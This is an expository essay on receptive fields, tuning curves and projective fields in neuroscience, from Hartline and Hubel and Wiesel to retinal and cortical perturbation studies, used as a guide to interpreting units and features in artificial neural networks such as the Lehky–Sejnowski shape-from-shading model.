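# Receptive and projective fields in neuroscience as a guide to explaining units in neural networks

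## What are receptive fields, tuning curves and projective fields?

In neuroscience, the receptive field of a neuron is the pattern of inputs that changes its activity. Its projective field is the pattern of its effects on the cells that come after it. A tuning curve plots the neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a bar of light. Physiologists have mapped the receptive fields of single neurons since the 1930s. The projective field did not have a name until 1988, and measuring it required newer recording methods.

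The distinction also applies to artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI. Researchers often try to explain these networks by describing which inputs activate each part, much as physiologists described neurons. Such a description may not show what the part does for the network, a difference with which neuroscientists have some experience.

### Inputs and outputs of a neuron

A neuron receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses, and these signals either excite or inhibit it. When excitation sufficiently outweighs inhibition, the neuron sends brief electrical impulses down its axon, a fibre that branches and ends in synapses on other cells. The impulses are nearly uniform, so a stronger response consists of more frequent impulses. According to Hartline's *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), one of the earliest results of recording from single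 fibres was that brighter light produces more impulses per second without making them larger.

Most of the classic examples come from vision. Light-sensitive receptors in the retina pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The route continues through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the primary visual cortex (or striate cortex) at the back of the head. Each cell between the two ends of this route is driven by some cells and drives others.

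### How physiologists came to describe neurons by what excites them

The physiologist Charles Sherrington used the term "receptive field" in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin from which touch sets off a scratch reflex. Hartline applied it to single neurons in 1938. He lifted thin bundles of nerve fibres from the surface of a frog's retina and split them until one active fibre remained. Some fibres fired for as long as the light was on, some fired only when it dimmed, and some fired when it came on and when it went off but not in between. A small moving spot affected a fibre only within about a square millimetre of retina. These areas overlapped heavily, so one patch of retina belonged to the receptive fields of many fibres, including fibres with quite different responses.

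Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, took over Hartline's definition, the area of retina that must receive light for a particular ganglion cell to discharge, and found structure inside it. In one cat ganglion cell, a spot 0.2 mm across produced impulses during illumination when it fell on the centre of the field. The same spot half a millimetre away produced impulses only after the light went off. Other cells had the opposite arrangement. The field was also not a fixed territory. It grew when Kuffler made the exploring spot brighter and contracted when he raised the background light. He suggested widening the definition to every area with an excitatory or inhibitory effect on the cell, including areas that cannot make it fire by themselves. That wider sense is the useful one for explaining a unit. (Engineers of image-processing networks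 often use the phrase more narrowly, for the patch of the image that can reach a unit at all.)

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began using the method in the cortex in 1958. For about a month they made almost no progress, because the cells did not respond to spots. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their projector when a cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line was within one narrow range of orientations.

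For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 45 cells, for two to nine hours each. One cell shows how a receptive field and a tuning curve relate. A round spot of light one degree wide in the centre of its receptive field excited it weakly. A spot eight degrees wide, which covered the whole field, had no effect. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, excited the cell strongly, but the same slit had no effect when horizontal. As the experimenters turned the slit towards vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum.

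The map of the receptive field explains these responses. The cell had an upright excitatory strip in the middle with inhibitory areas on both sides. A vertical slit covers the strip and misses the inhibitory areas, whereas a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and a large part of the inhibitory areas, so excitation and inhibition cancel. Plotting the response against the angle of the slit gives the cell's orientation tuning curve, which peaks at vertical and is zero at horizontal.

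Hubel and Wiesel later called cells of this kind "simple". A "complex" cell responds about equally well to a line of the right orientation anywhere in its field. Hubel thought that a simple cell might sum input from geniculate cells whose field centres lie in a row, and that a complex cell might sum input from many simple cells, but he noted in 1981 that nobody yet knew the exact connections behind orientation tuning. Both proposals concern where a cell's selectivity comes from and leave open what its output is for.

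A tuning curve describes only part of a receptive field, because it shows how a neuron responds as one property varies and the others stay fixed. Sejnowski (1987), in *Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, cautioned that single neurons rarely respond to one property alone and that their tuning curves are usually broad. He preferred to think of a cortical neuron as covering a volume in a space of many stimulus properties. On that view, the neuron's firing rate reflects the probability that the stimulus lies in the volume, and a tuning curve shows the firing rate along one line through it.

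The general procedure was explicit by the end of the 1950s. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, looked for the stimulus that caused the largest activity in one nerve fibre, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, such that changing everything else made little difference. Hubel and Wiesel hoped that comparing responses at successive stages would help explain what each stage contributes to perception. This was sensible, but it requires inferring what a cell is for from what excites it. The same inference is implicit in names such as "edge detector" and "bar detector".

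### Why the projective field went unmeasured

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) introduced the term "projective field" in *Network model of shape-from-shading* for the connections a neuron makes with neurons at later stages of processing. They had trained a small artificial network to judge the curvature of surfaces and found units in it that resembled Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Later physiologists have broadened the term. Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells and Its Modulation by Visual Context*, include every influence a cell has on the cells downstream, whether it passes through one synapse or through several intermediate cells. A wiring diagram might in principle show the connections, but measuring the influence requires an experiment.

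Measuring a projective field is much harder than mapping a receptive field. To map a receptive field, the experimenter needs only one electrode and a projector, and records from a cell while trying stimuli until it responds. To measure a projective field, the experimenter must drive one cell alone and record from many others at the same time, often without knowing which others matter. Images on a screen cannot drive a single cell in the cortex alone, because a bar that excites one orientation-tuned cell also excites many of its neighbours, and any of them could cause the changes seen further along. Anatomy helps only partly. Hubel mentions that by 1981 different layers of the cortex were known to send their fibres to different destinations, but knowing where a fibre goes is not enough to determine whether its signal excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

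There was an early exception, in an animal whose eye happens to avoid the problem. The eye of the horseshoe crab has coarse facets, and light on a single facet drives a single nerve fibre. Hartline noticed that stray room lights often slowed the fibre he was recording from, and traced this to inhibition from neighbouring facets. He and Floyd Ratliff then recorded from two fibres together. One gave 53 impulses in a second and a half when its facet was lit alone, and 43 when both facets were lit. The other fell from 46 to 35. For a larger group of receptors they wrote one equation per receptor:

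rₚ = eₚ − Σⱼ Kₚⱼ (rⱼ − tₚⱼ)

Here rₚ is the firing rate of receptor p, eₚ is the rate it would have without inhibition, Kₚⱼ is the strength with which receptor j inhibits it, and tₚⱼ is the rate that j must exceed to have any effect (below that rate the term is zero). The coefficients Kₚⱼ for a fixed p describe how the other receptors act on receptor p, while those for a fixed j describe how receptor j acts on all the others. The second set is effectively a projective field, although it isn't called one.

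Measuring projective fields in more complicated tissue had to wait for techniques that control one cell from the inside while monitoring many others. Asari and Meister changed the voltage within single bipolar cells of a salamander retina and recorded the impulses of many ganglion cells at once. They credit recent advances in method for making this possible. Projective fields are harder still to measure in the cortex, and *The 23 Problems*, a list of open questions in neuroscience, includes this one from Sejnowski: "What are the projective fields of cortical neurons?"

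### Units in an artificial network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons between a network's input and output are called hidden units. Each has incoming weights, which determine what activates it, and outgoing weights, which carry its activity to the next layer.

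*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with three units in one layer, labelled here A, B and C, and three in the next, labelled P, Q and R. A, B and C have activities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The incoming weights of P are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its activity is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The same weight matrix contains the outgoing weights of C, which are 1.01 to P, 3.05 to Q and −0.92 to R.

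With such a network anyone can do what physiologists could not. Ablation means removing or silencing a unit to see what changes, and steering means setting a unit's activity by hand and observing the change in output. Applied to unit C, with A and B left as they were, they give these results:

| Activity of C | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (normal) | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0 |
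| 1.2 (steered to double) | 1.27 | 3.40 | 0 |

C has a sizeable negative weight to R, but changing C here has no effect on R because A and B already hold R at zero. So even in a network of six units, a unit's effect depends on the activity of the other units. Feucht and Bau describe the same thing in a network that generates pictures of scenes. Switching on certain units makes the network draw extra doors where a door would be plausible, but not in the sky.

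The great advantage of working on artificial networks is access. The first advantage over neuroscience listed by Chris Olah, who studies the inside of such networks, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that researchers can get the responses of all neurons to any number of stimuli. They can also inspect the weights.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information between tokens. Another part consists of neurons much like P, Q and R. The incoming weights of such a neuron pick out a pattern in the residual stream, and its outgoing weights form a vector that it adds to the stream in proportion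 to its activity. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. A neuron can therefore affect the output directly, through its contribution to the final scores, and indirectly, through later layers that read what it added.

Single neurons are often poor units of explanation. Feucht and Bau report that Wes Gurnee and colleagues found some language-model neurons with a clear meaning, such as one for Python code, but also neurons in early layers that responded to several different word sequences. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as one element of the computation.

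A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, small network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features out of many. If x is the residual stream at some token, the activity of feature i and the rewritten vector are

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)  and  x ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where bᵢ and c are constants that training also sets. The encoder direction wᵢ detects the feature: the dot product is large when x points its way. The decoder direction dᵢ writes the feature back. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts its share, fᵢ dᵢ, from the residual stream; to steer with it, the researcher adds more of dᵢ.

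The autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled features or more. A common way to label one is to collect the texts on which it is most active and have a person or another language model describe what they have in common. Lettvin and colleagues used a similar procedure. Work on image networks also provides a precedent. Feucht and Bau recount that in 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed understanding a neuron by computing the input that makes it respond most.

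A label based only on the texts that activate a feature leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output. In most designs the encoder and decoder directions are separate sets of numbers, and neither shows how later layers will use the feature's output. Suppose two features are both active on French text, so that a label based on those texts would be "French" for both. One raises the scores of French words, while the other, through later layers, makes the model more likely to add an English translation in brackets.

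## What did the shape-from-shading network show?

In the 1980s, Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network of only 173 units, so they could inspect every connection. They found units that responded to similar inputs but served different functions. They first described the network in a course chapter, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), where they proposed the name "projective field" a year before the paper usually credited with it. Their later paper, *Neural network model of visual cortex for determining surface curvature…* (1990), gives the full account, including the response histograms and ablations.

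The project began with a doubt about whether simple cells find the boundaries of objects, as most researchers since Hubel and Wiesel had assumed. Boundaries take up little of a typical image, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The same cells also respond, less vigorously, to texture and to gradual changes of brightness, and Sejnowski and Lehky wondered whether those weaker responses carry useful information too. *Computational neuroscience* (Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland, 1988) describes a way to test such an idea by building a network whose units have the same response properties as real neurons and seeing whether it can perform the proposed computation.

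### The task

The computation here was to recover the shape of a surface from its shading. On a matte ball under a lamp, brightness falls off gradually as the surface turns away from the light, and people can roughly judge the curvature from this. Curvature at a point depends on direction. A cylinder, for example, curves around its axis but not along it. The largest and smallest values are the principal curvatures, and their directions always meet at right angles. The training surfaces were paraboloids, which have the form

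z = ½(k₁u² + k₂v²)

Here u and v are distances along those two directions, z is depth measured away from the viewer, and k₁ and k₂ are the principal curvatures at the centre. Positive values give a dome that bulges towards the viewer and negative values give a bowl. The network had to compute the two curvatures and the direction of the larger one, regardless of where the light was or where the surface lay within the image patch.

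Inferring shape from shading has no unique answer without further assumptions, because a dome lit from above can look the same as a bowl lit from below. Sejnowski and Lehky removed the ambiguity by always placing the light somewhere above. They also gave both curvatures the same sign, which excluded saddle shapes.

### Building and training the network

The network had three layers. The input layer had 122 units in two overlapping hexagonal arrays of 61. Their receptive fields were like those of Kuffler's ganglion cells, with one array responding best to a bright centre and the other to a dark one. A unit with such a field approximately measures the second derivative of brightness, so it doesn't respond to even light or to a steady ramp from dark to light. Sejnowski and Lehky noted that this tended to compensate for changes in the direction of the light.

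The output layer had 24 units in a grid of four rows and six columns. Each column had a different preferred orientation. The top two rows represented the smaller principal curvature, one row for convex surfaces and one for concave, and the bottom two rows did the same for the larger curvature. Each output unit was broadly tuned, so many combinations of curvature and orientation could produce the same activity in it. The pattern of activity across several units resolves this ambiguity, much as three broadly tuned types of colour receptor let people distinguish many colours. The scheme worked better for orientation than for curvature. In the 1987 version, the preferred curvatures were so far apart that their tuning curves did not overlap, and Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that the network represented the amount of curvature poorly.

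Between these layers were 27 hidden units, whose properties nobody specified. If xᵢ is the activity of input unit i, the activities of hidden unit j and output unit k are

hⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ)  and  yₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼ hⱼ + cₖ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and bⱼ and cₖ are constants. The 122 incoming weights wⱼᵢ of a hidden unit act as its receptive field, and its 24 outgoing weights vₖⱼ are its projective field. In all there are 3,942 weights.

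Training used 2,000 images and the back-propagation algorithm, which was then new. All weights started at small random values. After each image, the algorithm compared the 24 outputs with the correct ones and changed every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. For the weight from input i to hidden unit j, the change is proportional to

xᵢ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) · Σₖ vₖⱼ δₖ

where δₖ is the error signal at output k. The sum contains the hidden unit's outgoing weights. So the two fields develop together, and the projective field determines which errors shape the receptive field.

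After about 40,000 presentations, or twenty per image, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct ones. The network also did well on images outside the training set. Lehky and Sejnowski used back-propagation only to find suitable weights and did not propose that the brain learns this way.

### What the units looked like to a physiologist

Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields resembling those of simple cells, and a few developed circular ones. Lehky and Sejnowski then tested the units somewhat as physiologists test neurons in an anaesthetised cat. They presented simulated bars of light, varied their position, orientation, width and length, and recorded the responses. The hidden units with oriented fields had orientation tuning curves like those of simple cells.

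The units also responded more strongly to bars than to the curved surfaces in the training set. This is a problem for Lettvin and colleagues' search for the stimulus that produces the most activity. With these units, the search would have led to bars and probably stopped there, although the training images contained no bars or other sharp boundaries. Lehky and Sejnowski had excluded sharp boundaries so that shading would be the only cue.

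The output units also resembled cells in the cortex. They responded to a bar of the right orientation anywhere in their receptive fields, as complex cells do, because each received input from hidden units with the same preferred orientation but differently placed excitatory strips. Like many complex cells, they were also "end-stopped", meaning that they responded less when a bar extended beyond a certain length. Lehky and Sejnowski had trained these units to represent curvature, but a physiologist could reasonably have concluded from these responses that they detected short lines or the ends of lines.

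### Three patterns of outgoing connections

The hidden units looked different when Lehky and Sejnowski examined their connections to the output grid. Some had weights that varied across columns but hardly across rows, so they affected the network's estimate of orientation but had little effect on its estimate of the amount or sign of curvature. Others excited the rows for convex surfaces and inhibited the rows for concave surfaces, or the reverse, about equally in all six columns. The few units with circular receptive fields distinguished the rows for the larger curvature from those for the smaller one.

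| Hidden units | Receptive field | Outgoing weights differ between | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation units | Oriented, like a simple cell | Columns | Direction of greatest curvature |
| Sign units | Oriented, like a simple cell | Convex and concave rows | Whether the surface is a dome or a bowl |
| Relative-magnitude units | Circular | Rows for larger and smaller curvature | How the two curvatures compare |

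The sign units make the result interesting. A sign unit responds to a bar at one orientation and not at another, so its tuning curve suggests that it signals orientation, but it sends the output layer almost no information about orientation. The relative-magnitude units don't pose this problem, because their circular receptive fields already set them apart.

When Sejnowski and Lehky repeated the training from different random weights, the details of the receptive fields changed but the same three types appeared. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The surplus units developed no clear pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference.

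For the 1990 paper, Lehky and Sejnowski also plotted how often each hidden unit reached each level of activity over the whole set of images. Sign units were mostly either strongly active or nearly silent, so their histograms had two peaks. They behaved rather like on-off detectors, though they detected a property of surfaces, not edges. The other units, which represented orientation and relative magnitude, had graded responses and histograms with a single peak. They behaved more like filters, whose output varies smoothly with the image.

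They then removed hidden units one at a time. Removing a sign unit generally lowered the correlation with the correct output much more than removing one of the others, which is consistent with the histograms. A few removals improved it slightly. Part of the difference probably comes from how the output grid represents surfaces. If the sign is wrong, activity moves from the convex rows to the concave rows for both curvatures, whereas a small error in orientation only shifts it towards a neighbouring column. The ablations measured only how much the network's accuracy depended on each unit. The outgoing weights showed that the units it depended on most dealt with convexity.

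### The argument, and a simpler case

Lehky and Sejnowski's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Mapped with spots and bars, many of the hidden units resemble simple cells in the visual cortex.
2. Physiologists usually take a cell with such a receptive field to be a bar or edge detector.
3. The network computes curvature from images without sharp edges, so its hidden units contribute something other than edge detection.
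4. Among the units with oriented receptive fields, some pass on the orientation of the curvature and others pass on its sign. The difference is visible in their outgoing connections.
5. Therefore the receptive field of a unit is not enough to determine its function, and one must also examine its projective field.

The same reasoning applies to the cortex only in a limited way. If units with these receptive fields can compute curvature in a model, then finding such receptive fields in a cat does not establish that the cat's cells detect edges or that they compute curvature.

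The receptive fields of orientation units and sign units were similar but not identical, and a physiologist who had tried domes and bowls instead of bars might have noticed that some units strongly preferred one or the other. The two-peaked histograms give this some support. One might therefore object that input-side descriptions only need better stimuli, and that the projective field is just a convenient shortcut. I think this objection is partly right, but the physiologist would need to suspect that convexity mattered before testing for it, whereas the outgoing weights pointed to it directly.

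A smaller example shows why better stimuli cannot always solve the problem. Suppose that a network views a patch through two light sensors, one on the left and one on the right, and that it has two hidden units, each of which computes

h = max(0, left brightness − right brightness)

Unit 1 feeds an output for "edge" and unit 2 feeds an output for "surface slant", each with a weight of 1. Both uses are sensible, since brightness can fall from left to right because one object ends and a darker one begins, or because a single surface turns away from the light. With a left brightness of 0.8 and a right brightness of 0.3, the activities are as follows:

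| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Edge output | Slant output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit 1 removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unit 2 removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two units have the same activity for every possible pair of brightnesses, so no stimulus can distinguish them, and any tuning curve measured for one will fit the other exactly. Yet their functions differ, only because their signals go to different places. Removing unit 1 abolishes the edge output and leaves the slant output unchanged, and removing unit 2 does the opposite.

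A single unit that feeds both outputs can replace the two units, which simplifies the example further. Every input still produces the same outputs, but one unit now has two functions. Sejnowski and colleagues suggest that this could happen in the cortex, where the same simple cell might help detect edges through one circuit and compute curvature through another. In that case, "edge detector" would be a correct but incomplete description of the cell.

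The toy case is true by construction. It proves that tuning does not determine function in general, but it does not show how often units with matching tuning differ in function in networks of real interest. The shading network is one trained example in which units with similar, though not identical, tuning had different functions.

### How much the result supports

Lehky and Sejnowski grouped the hidden units by hand from diagrams of their weights, without a statistical test to decide the number of types or the boundaries between them. The 1987 chapter includes a caution that some receptive fields were irregular, and that several units might together provide information that is not apparent when each is examined alone. The claim that there are exactly three types is therefore less secure than the contrast between the clearest orientation units and the clearest sign units, which is all the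 argument requires.

The projective fields were also unusually easy to interpret. The hidden units projected straight to the output layer, with no feedback, no connections among themselves and no later stages, so 24 weights described every path by which a unit could affect the output. Lehky and Sejnowski also knew what each output represented because they had chosen the code. If the outputs had been unlabelled, the weights would still have shown that a sign unit excites two rows and inhibits the other two, but not that the rows represented convex and concave. A unit's function can be read from its outputs only if the meaning of its targets is known.

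In the 1990 paper, Lehky and Sejnowski also trained a version with no hidden units, in which the inputs connected directly to the outputs, and it did fairly well. Much of the task therefore doesn't require a separate stage for orientation, sign or relative magnitude. The functions of the three types describe how this network divided the task, and a network with another design might divide it differently. This weakens any suggestion that a brain would need cells like these to use shading, though it does little to weaken the claim that receptive fields can mislead.

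Sejnowski and colleagues stated that a working model can suggest hypotheses and rule some out, but cannot prove that the brain solves a problem in the same way. They predicted that, if the model was on the right track, end-stopped cells would be selective for surface curvature when tested with shaded images.

Later recordings partly support the broader idea that cells in the visual cortex use shading, though they come from area V4, a later stage than the primary visual cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed two monkeys images of eight deformed spheres, each lit from four directions, along with flat-looking controls made by rearranging or simplifying the same images. Of the 119 responsive neurons, 45% varied with the shape and 55% with the direction of the light. Selectivity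 was mostly weak, with the median neuron responding a little under twice as strongly to its best shape as to its worst. Most neurons (78%) responded differently to the solid and flat versions, but the solid ones didn't consistently produce stronger responses. Arcizet and colleagues could clearly separate the solid shapes from the controls only by considering the responses of all the neurons together. This resembles the distributed code in the model's output layer, where no single unit was informative enough.

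Later experiments with monkeys found stronger tuning. *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision* (2021) reports that about half of V4 neurons responded better, and with sharper tuning, to solid shapes conveyed by shading, reflections or differences between the two eyes' images. For almost 50 years, researchers had studied shape in V4 mainly in terms of flat patterns. As with the simple cell, their description of the cells followed the stimuli they had chosen.

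*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes more recent evidence from network models fitted to V4 responses to tens of thousands of natural images. In these models, sites that preferred shapes defined by contours also tended to prefer solid surfaces defined by shading or texture. Each site is a pixel in a wide-field recording, so the result may not hold for every neuron within it. Still, it makes it look even less safe to infer from a neuron's contour tuning that its role is to detect contours.

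All three studies concern what drives the cells, but none shows how a cell's response to shading affects the next stage, which Lehky and Sejnowski had argued one needs to know. The first direct measurements of cells' effects on the next stage came from the retina.

### A visible circuit that remained hard to understand

Lehky and Sejnowski conceded in 1990 that their network was still hard to understand even though they could see every connection in it. They could say what most hidden units contributed, but that does not explain how a few thousand weights together produce correct estimates of curvature as the lighting changes.

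Turner, Salganicoff and colleagues (1989) had made a similar criticism in *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination*. They argued that training a network makes its receptive and projective fields easy to examine, but often only moves the problem back one level, because someone must still work out what the fields compute. They studied a related task, estimating the slant of a textured surface. They first derived equations for how the spacing of a texture changes across the image as a surface tilts, and used them to predict the kind of receptive field that would detect a given slant. They then trained a network with 144 inputs and six outputs on the same task, and found receptive fields much like the predicted ones in its hidden layer.

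The predicted field has one axis for position in the image and another for the fineness of the texture. It has an elongated excitatory band with inhibition on both sides, like a simple cell's receptive field, but the tilt of the band corresponds to the slant of the surface. Turner and colleagues could interpret the hidden units because they already had a theory of the task. In the shading network, interpretation relied partly on the output code the designers had chosen.

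*Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992) takes a more pessimistic view, based on simple networks for the control of eye movements. It concludes that hidden units give "only arcane hints about network function", that they might become less interpretable as tasks become more complex, and that attempts to explain real neural networks cell by cell are futile. The shading network does not support such a strong conclusion. Once the output code is known, most of its useful units can be identified as carrying orientation, sign or relative magnitude, and the damage caused by removing a sign unit confirms that at least one of these labels identifies something important. But the labels still do not provide a procedure for computing curvature, even in a network with only one hidden layer of 27 units.

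## What happened when projective fields were measured in living tissue?

The retina is convenient for measuring projective fields. A piece of it keeps working outside the body, and all of its output leaves through the ganglion cells, so a flat grid of electrodes can record much of it at once. The experimenter can also raise or lower the voltage of a cell at an earlier stage by placing a fine electrode inside it.

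Researchers measured the projective fields of amacrine cells, the inhibitory neurons of the inner retina, early on. One type in the salamander has a small receptive field and responds for as long as the light there stays dim. Its output covers a much larger area and affects nearly every ganglion cell within reach of its branches. Exciting a single cell of this type makes nearby ganglion cells less sensitive to light and more distant ones more sensitive, without changing the time course of their responses. Nothing in the amacrine cell's receptive field suggests this reversal. The reversal appears even within the receptive field of a single ganglion cell, so the amacrine cell cannot simply be changing the sensitivity of the ganglion cell as a whole. It must be acting on the separate bipolar cell endings that supply the ganglion cell.

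### One bipolar cell and its targets

In their experiments on bipolar cells, Asari and Meister injected current into one cell for a second at a time, alternately exciting it and suppressing it. For each ganglion cell they recorded, they calculated

projection strength = (r₊ − r₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where r₊ and r₋ are the ganglion cell's average firing rates while the bipolar cell was excited and suppressed, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of those rates across trials. A positive value means that the ganglion cell fired more when the bipolar cell was excited, and a negative value means the opposite.

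The projective fields of 66 bipolar cells averaged 0.42 mm across and ranged from about 0.1 mm to more than 1 mm. The same cells' receptive fields averaged 0.16 mm. The projective fields were also patchy, since even a ganglion cell right next to the bipolar cell had only about a 50% chance of showing an effect. A single bipolar cell could excite some ganglion cells and inhibit others. Bipolar cells excite the cells they contact directly, so the inhibition must have passed through amacrine cells.

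Timing also varied. Some ganglion cells reached their peak firing rate 10 milliseconds after the current began, and others took a second. In related experiments on the same retina, one bipolar cell produced steady firing in one ganglion cell and a very short burst in another. Differences among the connections of individual bipolar cells accounted for 62% of the variation in peak timing, and differences between bipolar cells for 38%. Describing a bipolar cell as sending one signal to all its targets would therefore be misleading.

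Some of these effects travelled too far for a direct connection. The branches of a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell can touch only if the cells are within about 0.35 mm of each other, yet some bipolar cells excited ganglion cells more than 1 mm away. When Asari and Meister used drugs to block gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, the most distant effects disappeared. Blocking inhibition strengthened the projections but hardly changed their reach. Gap junctions therefore seem to spread the signal sideways, while inhibition from amacrine cells mostly weakens it.

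### The same cell in a different context

Asari and Meister made these measurements in darkness or under steady light. When they made the whole visual field flicker, most projections became weaker and the longest ones disappeared. A likely reason is that a ganglion cell already receiving a lot of input has many open channels in its membrane, so each additional input changes its voltage less.

They then showed a moving pattern only in a distant ring around the bipolar cell. This did not change the baseline activity of the bipolar cell or the nearby ganglion cells, but about 25% of the projections became weaker and about 10% became stronger. The changes depended on the types of both the bipolar cell and the ganglion cell. OFF cells respond to dimming, and ON/OFF cells respond to both dimming and brightening. Slow OFF bipolar cells gained influence over ON/OFF ganglion cells and lost influence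 over OFF ganglion cells. Fast OFF bipolar cells mostly lost influence over both.

This result is a bigger problem for an input-side description than the full-field result is. A recording from the bipolar cell alone would show no change, even though the cell's signal was now going to a different mix of targets. A projective field measured in one context is also incomplete, and Asari and Meister describe the projective field as dynamic, like the receptive field.

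### Does the receptive field of the next cell follow from the parts?

All signals from the outer retina reach the ganglion cells through bipolar cells, so it should be possible to predict a ganglion cell's receptive field from the two fields of the bipolar cells. Asari and Meister tested the simplest version of this idea:

R_G(x) = Σ_y R_B(x − y) · P_B(−y)

If the ganglion cell is at position 0 and a light flashes at position x, a bipolar cell at position y gives a response R_B(x − y), which depends on its distance from the light. It passes this response to the ganglion cell with strength P_B(−y), which depends on the distance between the two cells. The ganglion cell's response, R_G(x), is the sum of the contributions from all the bipolar cells.

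This operation is a convolution, which blurs one profile by the other. For two bell-shaped profiles the squares of the widths add, so the average diameters give a rough estimate of √(0.16² + 0.42²), or about 0.45 mm, for the ganglion cell receptive field. The measured receptive fields averaged 0.24 mm, which would require bipolar projective fields of only √(0.24² − 0.16²), or about 0.18 mm. Asari and Meister's calculation, which used the measured profiles, also gave a receptive field that was much too large.

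The first of their two explanations is that the two sides of the equation came from different conditions. They measured the projective fields in a quiet retina but mapped the receptive fields with a flickering checkerboard, and flicker shrinks projective fields. In keeping with this, ganglion cell receptive fields are generally larger when physiologists map them in the dark with small spots.

The second concerns inhibition that a single cell is too weak to trigger. Suppose an amacrine cell passes on a signal only when its total input exceeds 3, and each of five bipolar cells supplies 1. An experimenter who excites the bipolar cells one at a time will record no inhibition and predict none from all five together. But the five together supply 5, which is enough to trigger it. In the retina, this hidden inhibition would probably come mainly from bipolar cells some distance away, and would narrow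 the ganglion cell's receptive field. Asari and Meister think they missed many such effects.

The error came from combining the separate measurements as if a cell's effects stayed the same in every context and summed with those of other cells. The measurements could be correct under either explanation.

A similar calculation can succeed when these conditions are closer to being met. In *Synchronous inhibitory pathways create both efficiency and diversity in the retina* (2017), Manu, McIntosh and colleagues studied a type of amacrine cell whose voltage follows the light almost linearly, and what it contributes to the surround of a ganglion cell's receptive field, the outer region that opposes the centre. They measured how the amacrine cell responds over time to flickering lines, then injected randomly varying current into it and measured how the ganglion cell's firing followed. Convolving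 the two gave a predicted time course that matched the real surround with a correlation of 0.81 across 21 pairs of cells. The two opposite sides of a surround matched each other only slightly better, at 0.83.

A correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their size, so this was a more lenient test than predicting the width of a receptive field. Manu and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They recorded an amacrine cell's voltage during a visual stimulus, then repeated the stimulus while injecting current that either amplified or cancelled the recorded fluctuations. Amplifying them strengthened the ganglion cell's surround, and cancelling them sometimes made the surround almost disappear, with little effect on the centre's response. This method avoids much of the trouble with the bipolar cells because it changes the cell's output during normal vision, when the cell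 would be active anyway. Manu and colleagues still caution that the match was not guaranteed, since a cell that multiplies another pathway's signal could have an effect very different from its own receptive field.

### Stimulating single neurons in the visual cortex

In the cortex, excitatory neurons with similar tuning tend to have more and stronger direct connections with one another, so one might expect activity in one neuron to amplify activity in others like it. Some theories of vision instead predict that similar neurons suppress one another so that they don't send the same information twice.

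Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, tested these predictions in awake mice. They made a sparse set of excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex sensitive to light, then activated them one at a time with a laser while the mouse watched faint moving gratings. Each activation added about six impulses over a quarter of a second. They used a second laser and a fluorescent protein to monitor the surrounding neurons. For comparison, they aimed the first laser at spots with no light-sensitive neuron. They excluded neurons within 25 micrometres of the target because the laser might have activated them directly.

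The data covered 518 target neurons and 153,689 pairs. Although every target was excitatory, its average effect on other neurons was inhibitory. Neurons within about 70 micrometres became slightly more active, suppression peaked at around 110 micrometres, and beyond 300 micrometres the two effects balanced. Target neurons also suppressed neurons with similar tuning more than neurons with different tuning, but in a small group of pairs with very closely correlated activity, the effect was excitatory. Amplification therefore occurs, but much less often than one might expect from the direct connections. Paths through inhibitory neurons presumably outweigh the direct excitation in most pairs.

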